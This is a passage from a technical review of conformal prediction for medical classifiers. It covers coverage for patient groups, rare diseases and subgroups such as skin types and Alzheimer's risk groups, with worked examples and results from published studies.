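Most of the groups in this theorem are of no medical interest. A patient wants the forecast to be reliable for similar people and has little reason to care about coverage in an arbitrary collection of very different people. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider guarantees for a restricted class of groups. The class might be age bands for each sex, or all "neighbourhoods", each containing everyone within a certain distance of some point in feature space.

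One method takes a class of patient groups and computes a separate threshold for each group that has enough calibration patients. A new patient who belongs to several of these groups gets the largest of those groups' thresholds. With a small correction for sampling error, this guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group in the class that makes up at least a share δ of patients.

How much larger the prediction sets must be depends on how complex the class of groups is. Barber and colleagues measure this complexity by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points for which the groups in the class can pick out every possible subset. A class of 16 groups has a VC dimension of at most 4, because five points have 32 subsets and picking out each one would take 32 groups. With d features, the class of all neighbourhoods has a VC dimension of d + 1.

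If the VC dimension is small compared with δn/(log n)², where n is the number of calibration patients, the intervals are close to those the same method would give if the distribution were known. With δ = 0.10 and 100,000 calibration patients, δn/(log n)² is about 75. Neighbourhoods based on a dozen measurements have a VC dimension of 13, which may be small enough. But the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so a clinic can't use it to calculate how many patients it needs.

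At the other extreme, restricting the class of protected groups may gain nothing. For neighbourhoods, this happens once the number of features reaches 2n + 1, where n now counts all labelled patients, including those used for training. (The proof uses a slightly stronger guarantee, which must hold for all exchangeable data.) With 1,000 labelled patients, the threshold is 2,001 features. A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so protecting all neighbourhoods of raw photographs would be no easier than protecting arbitrary groups.

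Kaur and colleagues point out that even with a simple class, using the largest threshold can make intervals much wider than necessary. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès later developed a less conservative method for groups chosen in advance. Either approach may still under-cover a group that was not included.

### Scores that adapt to the patient

A developer might reasonably care more about actual coverage than provable coverage. Some conformal scores add up the model's probabilities, starting with the most likely diagnosis, so that difficult cases get larger sets. Kaur and colleagues stress that these scores still guarantee only marginal coverage, and that the sets are more likely to miss the correct diagnosis where the model's probabilities are far from the true ones.

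A simulation in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) shows how much the choice of score can matter. A single feature ranged from 0 to 10, and the outcome's standard deviation was 1 for feature values up to 8 and 5 for higher values. The target coverage was 80%. Lee and Ren trained on 500 cases, then repeated the calibration 500 times with 2,000 new cases each time.

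Lee and Ren first used the absolute error of a linear regression as the score, so every case got an interval of the same width. With this score, the standard method failed badly for some cases, probably those with a feature above 8. If the regression had fitted the average outcome perfectly, coverage would have been about 93% for values up to 8 and 28% for values above 8, or 80% overall. Lee and Ren then used a score based on estimates of the outcome's upper and lower quantiles, which let the width vary. Coverage was then good across the whole range.

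Adaptive scores are worth using, and in an easy problem they can remove most of the differences in coverage between patients. But the marginal guarantee is the same for adaptive and non-adaptive scores, so a clinic that checks only its overall coverage can't tell whether its score has done this.

### Limiting how many patients have poor coverage

The marginal guarantee limits the share of patients who can have poor coverage, but it does not identify them. Let m(x) be the probability that the prediction set misses the true answer for a patient with features x. The guarantee keeps the average of m(X) at or below α. At α = 0.10, no more than half of patients can have a miss probability of 20% or higher, because otherwise they alone would bring the average above 10%.

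This is an application of Markov's inequality. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, uses it to derive limits of this kind without assumptions about the data distribution. Colombo also uses Cantelli's inequality to derive a tighter limit that accounts for how much coverage varies between patients. For example, if the miss probability averages 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, at most 20% of patients can have a miss probability of 20% or higher. Colombo suggests using the variance of coverage across patients to measure how far a predictor is from treating individuals equally.

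Lee and Ren propose a target that allows some patients to have a high miss probability but limits their share. Their ideal requirement is that the average of m(X)^k be at most α^k, where m(X) is the miss probability for a patient with features X. With k = 1, this is marginal coverage. As k grows, high miss probabilities count for more, and the requirement approaches individual-conditional coverage. At α = 0.10, the requirement limits the share of patients with a miss probability of 20% or higher to at most (0.10/0.20)^k, which is 25% for k = 2 and 12.5% for k = 3.

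Estimating m(x)² is hard because each patient has only one outcome, which shows whether the set missed but not how likely it was to miss. Two patients with identical features would solve this, because the probability of missing both is m(x)². Since such pairs rarely exist, Lee and Ren divide the calibration cases into pairs and assign each pair a randomly chosen point in the space of features. A pair gets more weight if both cases are close to its point. They then choose the smallest threshold for which the weighted share of pairs with two misses is at most α², after an allowance for the new case.

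The resulting guarantee holds for any distribution and any sample size, but it applies to a miss probability averaged over a neighbourhood, not to m(x) itself. In the simulation with one feature, the method widened the intervals when the score was poor and reduced the miss probability for most cases. When the score was good, its intervals were similar to the standard ones.

Lee and Ren also ran a simulation with ten features, each between 0 and 5. The method kept the smoothed measure at its target, and the unsmoothed measure was close to the target. However, the neighbourhoods were very large. No two cases could be more than 15.8 units apart, and the widest setting gave a case at that distance 57% of the weight of a case at the centre. The smoothed miss probability was therefore close to an average over the whole population, which is much easier to control than coverage for individuals.

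A test used real data on 4,177 abalones, a type of shellfish, to predict age from sex and six physical measurements. The smoothed miss probability was at or below the target in almost all trials, which was not true of the standard method.

Higher values of k need far more data. At α = 0.10, a finite threshold requires at least about 100 pairs (200 calibration cases) for k = 2 and about 100,000 groups of five (500,000 cases) for k = 5. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 for most purposes.

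### Calibrating on confidence and a trust score

Kaur and colleagues replace the patient's full set of features with two numbers that help predict when a prediction set will miss the true label. They found that standard sets miss it most often when the classifier is confident and wrong. When the model didn't rank the true label first, coverage fell as its confidence in its top label rose, even among cases where the true label had a similar rank.

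The rank of the true label is unknown for a new patient, so a trust score, introduced by Jiang and colleagues in 2018, takes its place. The score is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image from any class other than the predicted one, divided by the distance to the nearest training image from the predicted class. A low score suggests that the prediction is wrong, because the image lies closer to another class.

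The threshold varies with the model's confidence and the trust score. In principle, this can guarantee coverage within chosen ranges of the two numbers. To save computation, the experiments used a smooth polynomial function instead, which makes that guarantee only approximate.

Kaur and colleagues tested the method on photographs of objects (ImageNet) and places (Places365), with a target coverage of 90%. They also used a "long-tail" version of each data set, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. They sorted test images into bins by confidence and trust score, then averaged the distance between each bin's coverage and 90%, counting over-coverage as well as under-coverage.

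| Data set | Gap, standard method (points) | Gap, trust-score method (points) | Set size, standard method | Set size, trust-score method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 6.35 | 4.37 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, long-tail | 4.47 | 2.21 | 50.4 | 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.78 | 4.38 | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Places365, long-tail | 5.55 | 1.72 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

The gap shrank on all four data sets. On ImageNet, the new sets were five times as large as the standard ones, which contradicts Kaur and colleagues' description of the new sets as not significantly larger. Coverage on ImageNet remained very uneven when the bins used the true label's rank instead of the trust score, with the gap falling from 33.1 to 23.7 points. The method depends on the trust score being a good substitute for that rank, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help otherwise.

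The medical test used Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs that covers 114 skin conditions and has far fewer images of dark skin than of light skin. The trust-score method did not use the skin-type labels. Coverage for the worst-covered skin type was 87% with this method and 86% with the standard method, each with a standard error of about one point. The average gap across skin types fell from 1.88 to 1.73 points, which could also be due to chance. The average set grew from 27 to 30 conditions, a long list for a dermatologist to work through.

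## Under-coverage of rare diseases

A clinic with earlier cases of melanoma can guarantee coverage for melanoma patients as a group, assuming only exchangeability. The impossibility result for individual patients doesn't apply to diseases, because it relies on features that almost never recur, such as a patient's exact photograph, while a clinic sees the same diagnoses repeatedly.

Class-conditional coverage treats each possible diagnosis as a class and requires the prediction sets to meet the coverage target within every class. Sets that do so also meet the target overall.

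### What coverage of a disease measures

Coverage of melanoma is a form of sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom a test identifies. Here, the test is positive if the prediction set includes "melanoma". In a classifier's ordinary sensitivity, a melanoma counts as found only if the model ranks it first, but here the set "mole or melanoma" also counts. High sensitivity is easy to achieve if many false alarms are allowed, since a system that listed melanoma for everybody would cover 100% of melanomas.

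Class-conditional coverage is coverage among patients with the same disease, whatever their lesions look like. It is easily confused with coverage given the patient's features, which is coverage among patients whose lesions look the same, whatever disease they have. If a tenth of melanomas look exactly like harmless moles, the sets can leave out "melanoma" for all of those patients and still cover 90% of melanomas.

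The probability that a listed diagnosis is correct also differs from coverage. The skin clinic's pooled threshold puts "melanoma" in the set whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.20. Three of the nine calibration melanomas met this condition, so coverage of melanoma is 33%. Suppose 12 of the 90 moles met it too. "Melanoma" then appears in 15 sets and is correct in three, or 20%. This 20% is the positive predictive value, which depends on how common melanoma is among the clinic's patients.

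### How large the shortfall is in practice

Mehrtens and colleagues found coverage above the target for moles and below it for six other skin conditions, including melanoma. They trained five networks on HAM10K, a public collection of skin-lesion images, and calibrated each network ten times on 500 randomly chosen images, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The networks classified about 78% of images correctly. The study used the adaptive score, which adds up the model's probabilities and gives harder images larger prediction sets, but melanoma coverage still fell below the target. The exact size of that shortfall is unclear because the paper plots each condition's coverage as a curve without giving figures.

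*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) reports a benchmark on 15 data sets, each with one common and one rare class. The benchmark combined seven types of model with three ways of treating the model's probabilities and ten random splits, for a total of 3,150 runs. With pooled calibration and a 90% target, coverage of the rare class averaged 30.5%. An adaptive score raised the average to 55.6%.

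Three of the 15 data sets are medical and concern malignant findings on mammograms (2.3% of cases), thyroid disease (6.1%) and readmission to hospital within 30 days (11.2%). The most extreme result, 0.8% coverage with gradient-boosted models, came from data on failing truck components. It shows how badly pooled calibration can fail, but not that prediction sets miss nearly every case of any particular disease.

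The shortfall was much smaller in a study of cancer images. *Ensuring Class-Conditional Coverage for Pathological Workflows* (Narendra, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested pooled calibration on cells from cervical smears and on slides of breast tissue. At a 90% target, the average shortfall across classes was 4.59 percentage points for the smears and 4.44 for the breast tissue, counting classes at or above the target as zero. This average could hide a large shortfall in one class, and the two-page paper doesn't give coverage for each class.

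Healthy patients can be the under-covered class when they are rarer than patients with the disease. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* includes a test on PneumoniaMNIST, a dataset of children's chest X-rays in which most of the children have pneumonia. Overall coverage was 90.0%, but it was 92.0% for pneumonia and 84.2% for healthy lungs.

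A developer cannot always identify the worst-covered disease by counting cases. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, calibrated four models on the HAM10K images and tested them on skin images from other sources, with a 95% coverage target. The worst-covered disease varied with the model and the source of the images. In one test, a method that adapted its threshold to calibration images resembling each test image reached 96.4% coverage overall, but only 77.0% for actinic keratosis, a precancerous growth.

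### Giving each disease its own threshold

Per-class calibration corrects the under-coverage by computing a separate threshold for each diagnosis. It is a case of Mondrian conformal prediction, named after the painter who divided his canvases into rectangles.

1. Train the model and score the calibration cases as before.
2. Sort the calibration cases by their true label. Write n_y for the number of cases with label y.
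3. For each class, take the k_y-th smallest of its scores, where k_y = ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉. This is the threshold for that class, and it is infinite if k_y is larger than n_y.
4. For a new patient, compute the score of each possible label and include the label if its score is at or below its own class's threshold.

The clinic can use these thresholds without knowing the new patient's diagnosis, because it tests every label against the threshold for that label.

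If the patient has a melanoma, the set contains the true label exactly when the patient's score passes the test for "melanoma", which compares it with the scores of earlier melanomas. The patient is exchangeable with those earlier cases, so the counting argument from the standard method applies within the class. Without ties, the new score passes with probability k_y/(n_y + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The test for "mole" affects the size of the set but not whether it contains "melanoma". The same argument works for a patient with a mole, with the labels swapped.

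For the clinic's nine melanomas, k = ⌈10 × 0.90⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the largest of their nine scores. If that score is 0.97, the set includes "melanoma" whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.03. For the 90 moles, k = ⌈91 × 0.90⌉ = 82. If the 82nd smallest score is 0.60, the set includes "mole" whenever its probability is at least 0.40. Lesion B, with probabilities of 0.85 for mole and 0.15 for melanoma, previously got only the label "mole" and now gets both.

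The table shows both methods applied to the 99 calibration lesions, assuming that the model gave melanoma a probability of at least 0.03 for 40 of the 90 moles and at most 0.60 for each of the nine melanomas.

| | Pooled calibration | Per-class calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas with "melanoma" in the set | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Moles with "mole" in the set | 87 of 90 | 82 of 90 |
| Moles with "melanoma" in the set | 12 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
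| Lesions with both labels | 12 | 41 |
| Average set size | 1.12 | 1.41 |

The sets include "melanoma" for all nine calibration melanomas because the threshold is their largest score. For a future melanoma, the probability that the set includes "melanoma" is 9/10. The list is less specific than before, because "melanoma" now appears in 49 sets and is correct in nine of them, or 18%. Eight patients with moles get a set that contains only "melanoma", because the clinic has lowered coverage of moles from 97% to about 90%. It could avoid this by keeping the higher pooled threshold for moles, but then more sets would contain both labels.

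With two labels, choosing the threshold for "melanoma" is the same as choosing the probability cut-off at which the model reaches 90% sensitivity. The number of false alarms at that cut-off depends on how well the model separates melanomas from moles, and calibration can't change that separation.

Per-group calibration is simpler because the clinic knows the patient's age band or skin tone in advance. The developer computes a threshold from each group's calibration cases, and the clinic tests every label against the threshold for the patient's group. Covering every disease within every group requires a threshold for each combination of disease and group. Mehrtens and colleagues warn that collecting enough cases for every combination may be difficult. They also consider it debatable whether a clinic with that much data should use it to improve the classifier instead.

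Medical researchers already use per-class calibration. *Enhancing Patient Selection in Sepsis Clinical Trials Design* describes a model that predicts whether a patient with sepsis will die rapidly, remain ill or recover. Its developers calibrated it separately for each outcome because the three were not equally common.

### How much longer the lists become

In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, per-class calibration raised average coverage of the rare class from 30.5% to 92.2%. The average set grew from 1.04 to 1.36 labels, out of only two possible labels. The share of cases whose set did not contain exactly one label rose from 12.5% to 38.3%, and Singh and colleagues propose sending all such cases to a human reviewer.

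Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov also applied per-class calibration to their four drug data sets. The cost was greatest where pooled calibration had failed most severely.

| Property predicted | Rare-class coverage, pooled | Rare-class coverage, per-class | Average set size, pooled | Average set size, per-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks an enzyme | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Crosses into the brain | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 | 1.26 |
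| Triggers a stress response | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Failed trials because of toxicity | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 | 1.75 |

The prediction sets averaged 1.75 of the two labels, so at least three quarters of the compounds in the toxicity data got both. The model could hardly tell toxic compounds from safe ones at this level of sensitivity, and pooled calibration had hidden this by leaving out the rare label. The 94.6% is above the target partly because of rounding. With about 28 toxic compounds for calibration, k = ⌈29 × 0.90⌉ = 27, and the expected coverage is 27/29, or 93%.

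Narendra and colleagues report that per-class calibration reduced the average coverage shortfall to exactly zero on both cancer data sets, at 90% and 95% targets. This is better than the method should do, because coverage normally scatters around the target and some classes fall slightly below it in any test. The result may be because, by their description, they test every label against every class's threshold and combine the resulting sets, which has the same effect as using the loosest threshold for all labels. This would over-cover most classes and enlarge the prediction sets, but they don't report set sizes.

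Good coverage can be of little use when the prediction sets are large. Akhtar and Tanveer tested per-class calibration on an external dataset with seven skin conditions. Averaged over four models, it raised coverage of the worst-covered condition from 44.0% to 80.9%, but the average set contained 6.08 of the seven conditions, and already contained 5.95 with pooled calibration. Coverage remained below the 95% target because the new images differed from the calibration images.

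Akhtar and Tanveer propose adjusting the threshold only for diseases with low coverage, which they identify using separate validation images. Each of these diseases gets the larger of its ordinary threshold and its own class threshold. The method also gives no prediction set for unfamiliar images. Among the remaining images, coverage of the worst-covered condition rose to 97.0%, and the average set contained 6.71 of the seven conditions. On a second collection, with five conditions, the average set contained 4.99 of them. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that if the model's representation of the images doesn't distinguish between diseases, calibration can't recover the distinction.

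The problem is worse when there are many classes and few calibration cases for each. At α = 0.10, per-class calibration gives an infinite threshold to any class with fewer than nine calibration cases, so that class's label enters every patient's set. Thresholds based on slightly more cases are finite but noisy. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) and *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) both identify overly large sets as the main weakness of per-class calibration for rare classes. Several methods therefore produce smaller sets by giving up part of the guarantee or adding another condition for including a label.

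### Sharing a threshold between similar classes

Ding and colleagues proposed clustered conformal prediction, which groups classes with similar scores so that they can share calibration data. The scores reflect how well the model handles each class, so diseases in the same cluster need not be medically related.

The developer splits the calibration set in two. They use the first part to summarize each class by a few quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90% quantile, and then group classes with similar quantiles into clusters using a standard algorithm (k-means). They use the second part to compute one threshold for each cluster from all cases whose label belongs to that cluster. A new patient's prediction set includes every label whose score is at or below its cluster's threshold.

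This guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α within each cluster and at least 1 − α − ε for each class, where ε is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in the same cluster. If those distributions were identical, ε would be zero and each class would also have coverage of at least 1 − α, but a developer can't confirm from limited data that they are exactly identical.

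Ding and colleagues compared the three approaches on large image collections, using a 90% coverage target. The gap in the table is the average absolute difference between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points. ImageNet's classes are similar in size, while the version of iNaturalist they used, a collection of wildlife photographs, has 663 classes of very unequal size.

| Data set and average calibration cases per class | Gap: pooled | Gap: per-class | Gap: clustered | Set size: pooled | Set size: per-class | Set size: clustered |
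|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 23.0 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet, 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| iNaturalist, 20 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 3.1 | 364.0 | 3.4 |
| iNaturalist, 75 | 7.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 55.3 | 3.8 |

Clustering worked well on ImageNet, where it reduced the coverage gap and added less than one label to the average prediction set. When class sizes were unequal and cases were few, it improved coverage only slightly. A class with too few cases to estimate its score distribution goes into a leftover category, which uses the pooled threshold. A very rare disease would fall into this category and be no better protected from under-coverage than it was without clustering.

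For classes with no calibration cases, the predicted thresholds of Octadion and colleagues are an option, but they guarantee only marginal coverage.

### Limiting a label by its rank

A high threshold for a rare disease puts it in the prediction sets of many patients for whom the model gives it a very low probability. *Conformal Prediction for Class-wise Coverage via Augmented Label Rank Calibration* (Shi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) presents RC3P, a method that removes the disease from some of these sets by adding a second condition. RC3P includes a label only if its score is at or below the threshold for its class and its rank among the model's predictions for that image is within the limit for that class.

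The rank limit and the score threshold share the permitted error rate, α. Suppose α = 0.10 and the model ranks "melanoma" among its top three diagnoses for 94% of melanomas. A rank limit of three then misses 6% of melanomas, so the score threshold may miss at most another 4% if coverage for melanoma is to be at least 90%. The method uses the smallest rank limit that misses less than 10% of melanomas.

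Unlike clustering, RC3P keeps the full class-conditional guarantee for any model and data distribution. However, the proof assumes that the share of melanomas outside the top three is known. A clinic must estimate that share from its own cases, and an estimate from nine melanomas would be very rough.

Shi and colleagues trained classifiers on four collections of everyday images, with some classes much rarer than others. On average, RC3P's sets were about a quarter smaller than those from per-class calibration or clustering, whichever gave the smaller sets. In one test with 100 classes, RC3P's sets averaged 22.0 labels, compared with 51.0 for per-class calibration and 37.6 for clustering. In the collection with only ten classes, RC3P's sets were the same size as those from per-class calibration, so it may offer little to a clinic that distinguishes a handful of diagnoses.

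Shi and colleagues kept the calibration and test sets balanced, with unequal classes only in the training data. This avoids the hardest part of the problem for a rare disease.

### Adjusting for how common a disease is

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, studied datasets where calibration cases are also scarce. Their main example is plant identification, where a few species account for most photographs and many have only a handful. They found that RC3P produced large prediction sets in this setting, and that clustering treated the rarest species much as the standard method does. Their own methods guarantee only marginal coverage but are meant to improve the trade-off between set size and coverage of rare classes.

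One of these methods, prevalence-adjusted softmax, divides the model's probability for each label by that label's share of the training data. The developer then computes a single pooled threshold for the new score. Suppose the skin clinic's training data had the same mix as its calibration data, about 91% moles and 9% melanomas. For lesion B, the ratio is 0.85/0.91 = 0.93 for mole and 0.15/0.09 = 1.7 for melanoma, so melanoma now ranks first.

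By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the probability of such a photograph among patients with that disease. The ranking therefore reflects how typical the lesion is of each disease, regardless of how common the disease is. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, no other sets of the same average size would have higher macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the class coverages. Some classes can still have very low coverage when macro-coverage is high.

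Ding, Fermanian and Salmon tested this on photographs of 1,081 plant species with a 90% marginal target.

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration | 1.57 | 421 |
| Prevalence-adjusted softmax | 2.57 | 180 |
| Per-class calibration | 780 | 0 |

Increasing the average prediction set by one label more than halved the number of badly covered species. Still, for a sixth of the species, the sets omitted the correct label more than half the time. A hospital that needs reliable coverage of a specific cancer could not depend on this method alone.

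A weighted version lets the user favour chosen classes by multiplying their ratios by a constant. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon used it for 33 threatened plant species, with weights up to 1,000 times those of other species. Coverage of the threatened species rose, the average prediction set grew slightly, and coverage of the other species showed no visible change. A clinic could weight dangerous diseases similarly, though the plant results don't show how well this would work when a dangerous disease closely resembles a common one.

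Their other method takes a weighted average of the pooled threshold and the class's own threshold. Suppose the pooled threshold is 0.80 and a species has so few cases that its own threshold is 1, which puts it in every set. With 99% of the weight on its own threshold, the result is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.998, so the species needs a probability of at least 0.002, which is enough to exclude it from most sets. On the plant data, moving from 100% to 99% weight cut the average set from 780 species to 7.6. The guarantee falls to marginal coverage of at least 1 − 2α, or 80% at α = 0.10, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

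The best compromise also depends on who uses the prediction set. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon simulated an expert who always recognises the correct species if the set contains it, and a user who picks from the set at random. Per-class calibration worked well for the expert, but its huge sets were nearly useless to the random picker. Prevalence-adjusted sets worked reasonably well for both. The simulation doesn't include the time an expert needs to search a large set.

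### Using the order of disease stages

Some rare classes are stages of a disease, and their order provides extra information. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) studies diabetic damage to the retina, which doctors grade from 0 (none) to 4 (proliferative). Grade 3 (severe) made up only 5% of the training images. Hasan and colleagues required each prediction set to be an unbroken run of grades, so a set containing grades 2 and 4 must also contain grade 3.

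They tested this on images from a different collection, where the coverage guarantee no longer applied. With one network and a 95% target, an ordinary adaptive score gave 90.7% coverage overall but only 75.0% for grade 3. The unbroken sets raised grade 3 coverage to 94.5%, while the average set grew only from 2.89 to 3.03 grades. The grade 3 figures are based on 84 images. Grade 4, which has no higher grade, did not benefit in the same way. With another network and a 90% target, its coverage was 68.8% with unbroken sets and 70.6% without them.

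## Under-coverage of patient subgroups

A clinic can meet its coverage target for every disease and still under-cover older patients or those with dark skin. Group-conditional coverage prevents this by requiring the target level within every group. Romano, Barber and colleagues call it equalized coverage when the target level is the same for every group.

Equal coverage by disease does not imply equal coverage by group, or vice versa. Suppose a skin clinic has 1,000 patients, with 250 in each combination of age and diagnosis. The table shows three ways to reach 90% coverage overall.

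| Patients | Equal by diagnosis only | Equal by age only | Equal by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, mole | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Younger, melanoma | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| Older, mole | 85% | 95% | 80% |
| Older, melanoma | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| All with moles | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| All with melanoma | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| All younger | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| All older | 85% | 90% | 90% |

In the last column, the clinic meets its coverage target for both diagnoses and both age groups, but the prediction set omits melanoma for one in five younger patients who have it.

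Per-group calibration achieves group-conditional coverage, whereas a pooled threshold leaves coverage uneven whenever the groups need different thresholds. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Burden of Achieving Fairness in Conformal Prediction*, prove a lower limit on this unevenness. If the calibration set is large and the score distributions are reasonably smooth, then

standard deviation of the groups' coverages ≥ m × standard deviation of the groups' own thresholds,

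where m reflects how densely the scores lie between the pooled threshold and each group's own threshold. Suppose two equally large groups need thresholds of 0.70 and 0.90, so the standard deviation is 0.10. If at least 5% of each group's cases lie in every stretch of 0.10 between those values, m is at least 0.5, and the two coverages must differ by at least 10 percentage points. Separate thresholds remove this difference, but Gao and colleagues show that it generally reappears as a difference in the size of the groups' prediction sets.

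### Skin tone in dermatology photographs

In *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021) compared pooled and per-group calibration on Fitzpatrick 17k, the collection on which Kaur and colleagues later tested their trust score. The collection contains 16,577 photographs from two dermatology atlases. Apart from some unrated ones, each photograph is rated on the Fitzpatrick scale from type 1 (the lightest skin) to type 6 (the darkest). Only about 4% of the collection is type 6.

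Lu and colleagues trained a network five times from different random starting points. They used the adaptive score and computed either one threshold for everybody or one for each skin type. To measure unevenness, they averaged the difference in coverage over all pairs of skin types. They did the same for the average number of conditions in a set.

| Coverage target | Coverage difference, pooled (points) | Coverage difference, per-group (points) | Set-size difference, pooled | Set-size difference, per-group |
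|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 70% | 4.8 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 43.8 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 20.2 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

They conclude that per-group calibration reduces coverage differences over a wide range of confidence levels. It does so at targets of 80% and below, but not at 90%, the level on this list that a clinic is most likely to choose. There may have been little to correct at 90%. If two skin types each had 300 test photographs and a true coverage of exactly 90%, chance alone would make their measured coverages differ by about 2 points on average.

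Per-group calibration had a much clearer effect on set size, giving longer lists to patients with skin types 1 and 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that type 6 is harder because the collection contains so few examples, and that type 1 is harder because more of its conditions are malignant. The explanation for type 1 is doubtful, since 15% of photographs show malignant conditions in both type 1 and type 2, yet Lu and colleagues report no similar increase for type 2.

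The study plots coverage for each skin type but gives no figures, so the size of any shortfall for dark skin is unclear. Kaur and colleagues also found small gaps between skin types on these photographs, far below the 30-point gap in the hypothetical example from Mehrtens and colleagues. But photographs from an atlas are not a sample of any clinic's patients, so a clinic would have to measure the gap among its own patients.

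### When a system declines to answer

Abstention complicates comparisons between groups. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) presents TRUECAM, a system that identifies lung cancer subtypes from images of tissue slides. It discards ambiguous regions of the slide and uses conformal prediction to control the error rate. According to the journal version, *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, the system reaches its coverage target by abstaining on uncertain cases. The target applies to a chosen proportion of all classifications, so it is a marginal guarantee and does not ensure equal coverage for men and women or for patients of different races.

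Even when two groups have equal coverage, they can differ in how often the system abstains and how often its single answers are wrong. Suppose a system of this kind distinguishes two subtypes and abstains whenever the prediction set contains both. Its coverage is 90% for men and for women, but it abstains for 10% of the men and 60% of the women. An abstention never counts as a miss, because a set with both labels must contain the true one. If no sets are empty, all the misses are among the single answers, which are wrong for 10 of every 90 men (11%) and 10 of every 40 women (25%) who receive one. A useful comparison by sex or race would include the abstention rate and the error rate of single answers alongside coverage.

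### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

Zhong and colleagues examined many more patient groups, using forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease develops. Their data came from 400 participants in ADNI and 658 in OASIS-3, two long-running studies of ageing and dementia. A model used data from a single visit to forecast each person's test results 12, 24 and 48 months later. It forecast 26 measures in ADNI and seven in OASIS-3, including measures of amyloid and tau (proteins that build up in the disease), brain degeneration and cognition.

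They tested two forecasting models. The latent ODE describes a patient's course with a differential equation, and the normalizing flow learns the joint distribution of all the measures. They scored each visit by dividing the error in each measure by an estimate of its usual spread and taking the largest result. One threshold then determines the intervals for all the measures. A visit counts as covered only if every available measure falls inside its interval.

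The audit used nine attributes:

- genetic risk, as carrying the APOE4 gene variant and as the number of copies;
- sex, age, education and race;
- diagnosis, a dementia rating called CDR-SB and a cognitive test called the MMSE.

OASIS-3 lacked the diagnosis attribute, which left 17 pairs of cohort and attribute. Combining each pair with two models and two coverage targets (90% and 95%) gave 68 combinations. Zhong and colleagues chose the highest-risk group for each attribute before looking at coverage. Sex has no obvious high-risk group, so they used men by convention.

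With pooled calibration, coverage for groups with high genetic risk or more severe disease was on average 6.1 percentage points below the target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). For demographic groups, the average shortfall was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 1.7), but some of these groups were still poorly covered. Coverage was about 5 points below the target for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points below it for those with 12 or fewer years of education.

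The shortfall also differs between the models. For the normalizing flow in ADNI, it averages only 2.8 points across the five clinical groups at the 90% target. The latent ODE therefore probably accounts for much of the overall 6.1 points.

Zhong and colleagues' headline claim is harder to interpret. In the abstract, they state that population-level intervals, which use a pooled threshold, under-covered high-risk groups in 57 of the 68 combinations. Under-coverage here means coverage more than one point below the target. In the body of the paper, they instead attribute the 57 failures to "a standard recipe", and report that pooled calibration under-covered 44% of high-risk groups and per-group calibration 71%. If these percentages refer to the same 68 combinations, pooled calibration failed in about 30 of them and per-group calibration in about 48. The 57 are probably the combinations in which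 at least one of the two methods failed.

### Where per-group calibration lowered coverage

The table shows coverage in ADNI for the normalizing flow at a 90% target. The last column is for a modified procedure that Zhong and colleagues propose.

| High-risk group | Pooled | Per-group | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOE4 carriers | 88.9% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
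| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
| Dementia rating above 4 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Cognitive test score below 24 | 88.9% | 71.1% | 88.9% |
| Aged 80 or over | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| 12 years of education or fewer | 91.1% | 83.9% | 92.9% |
| Non-White | 95.1% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Men | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |

Many of these percentages are rough. The group with a dementia rating above 4 had only 40 test visits. Pooled calibration covered 33 of them, compared with 36 at the target rate.

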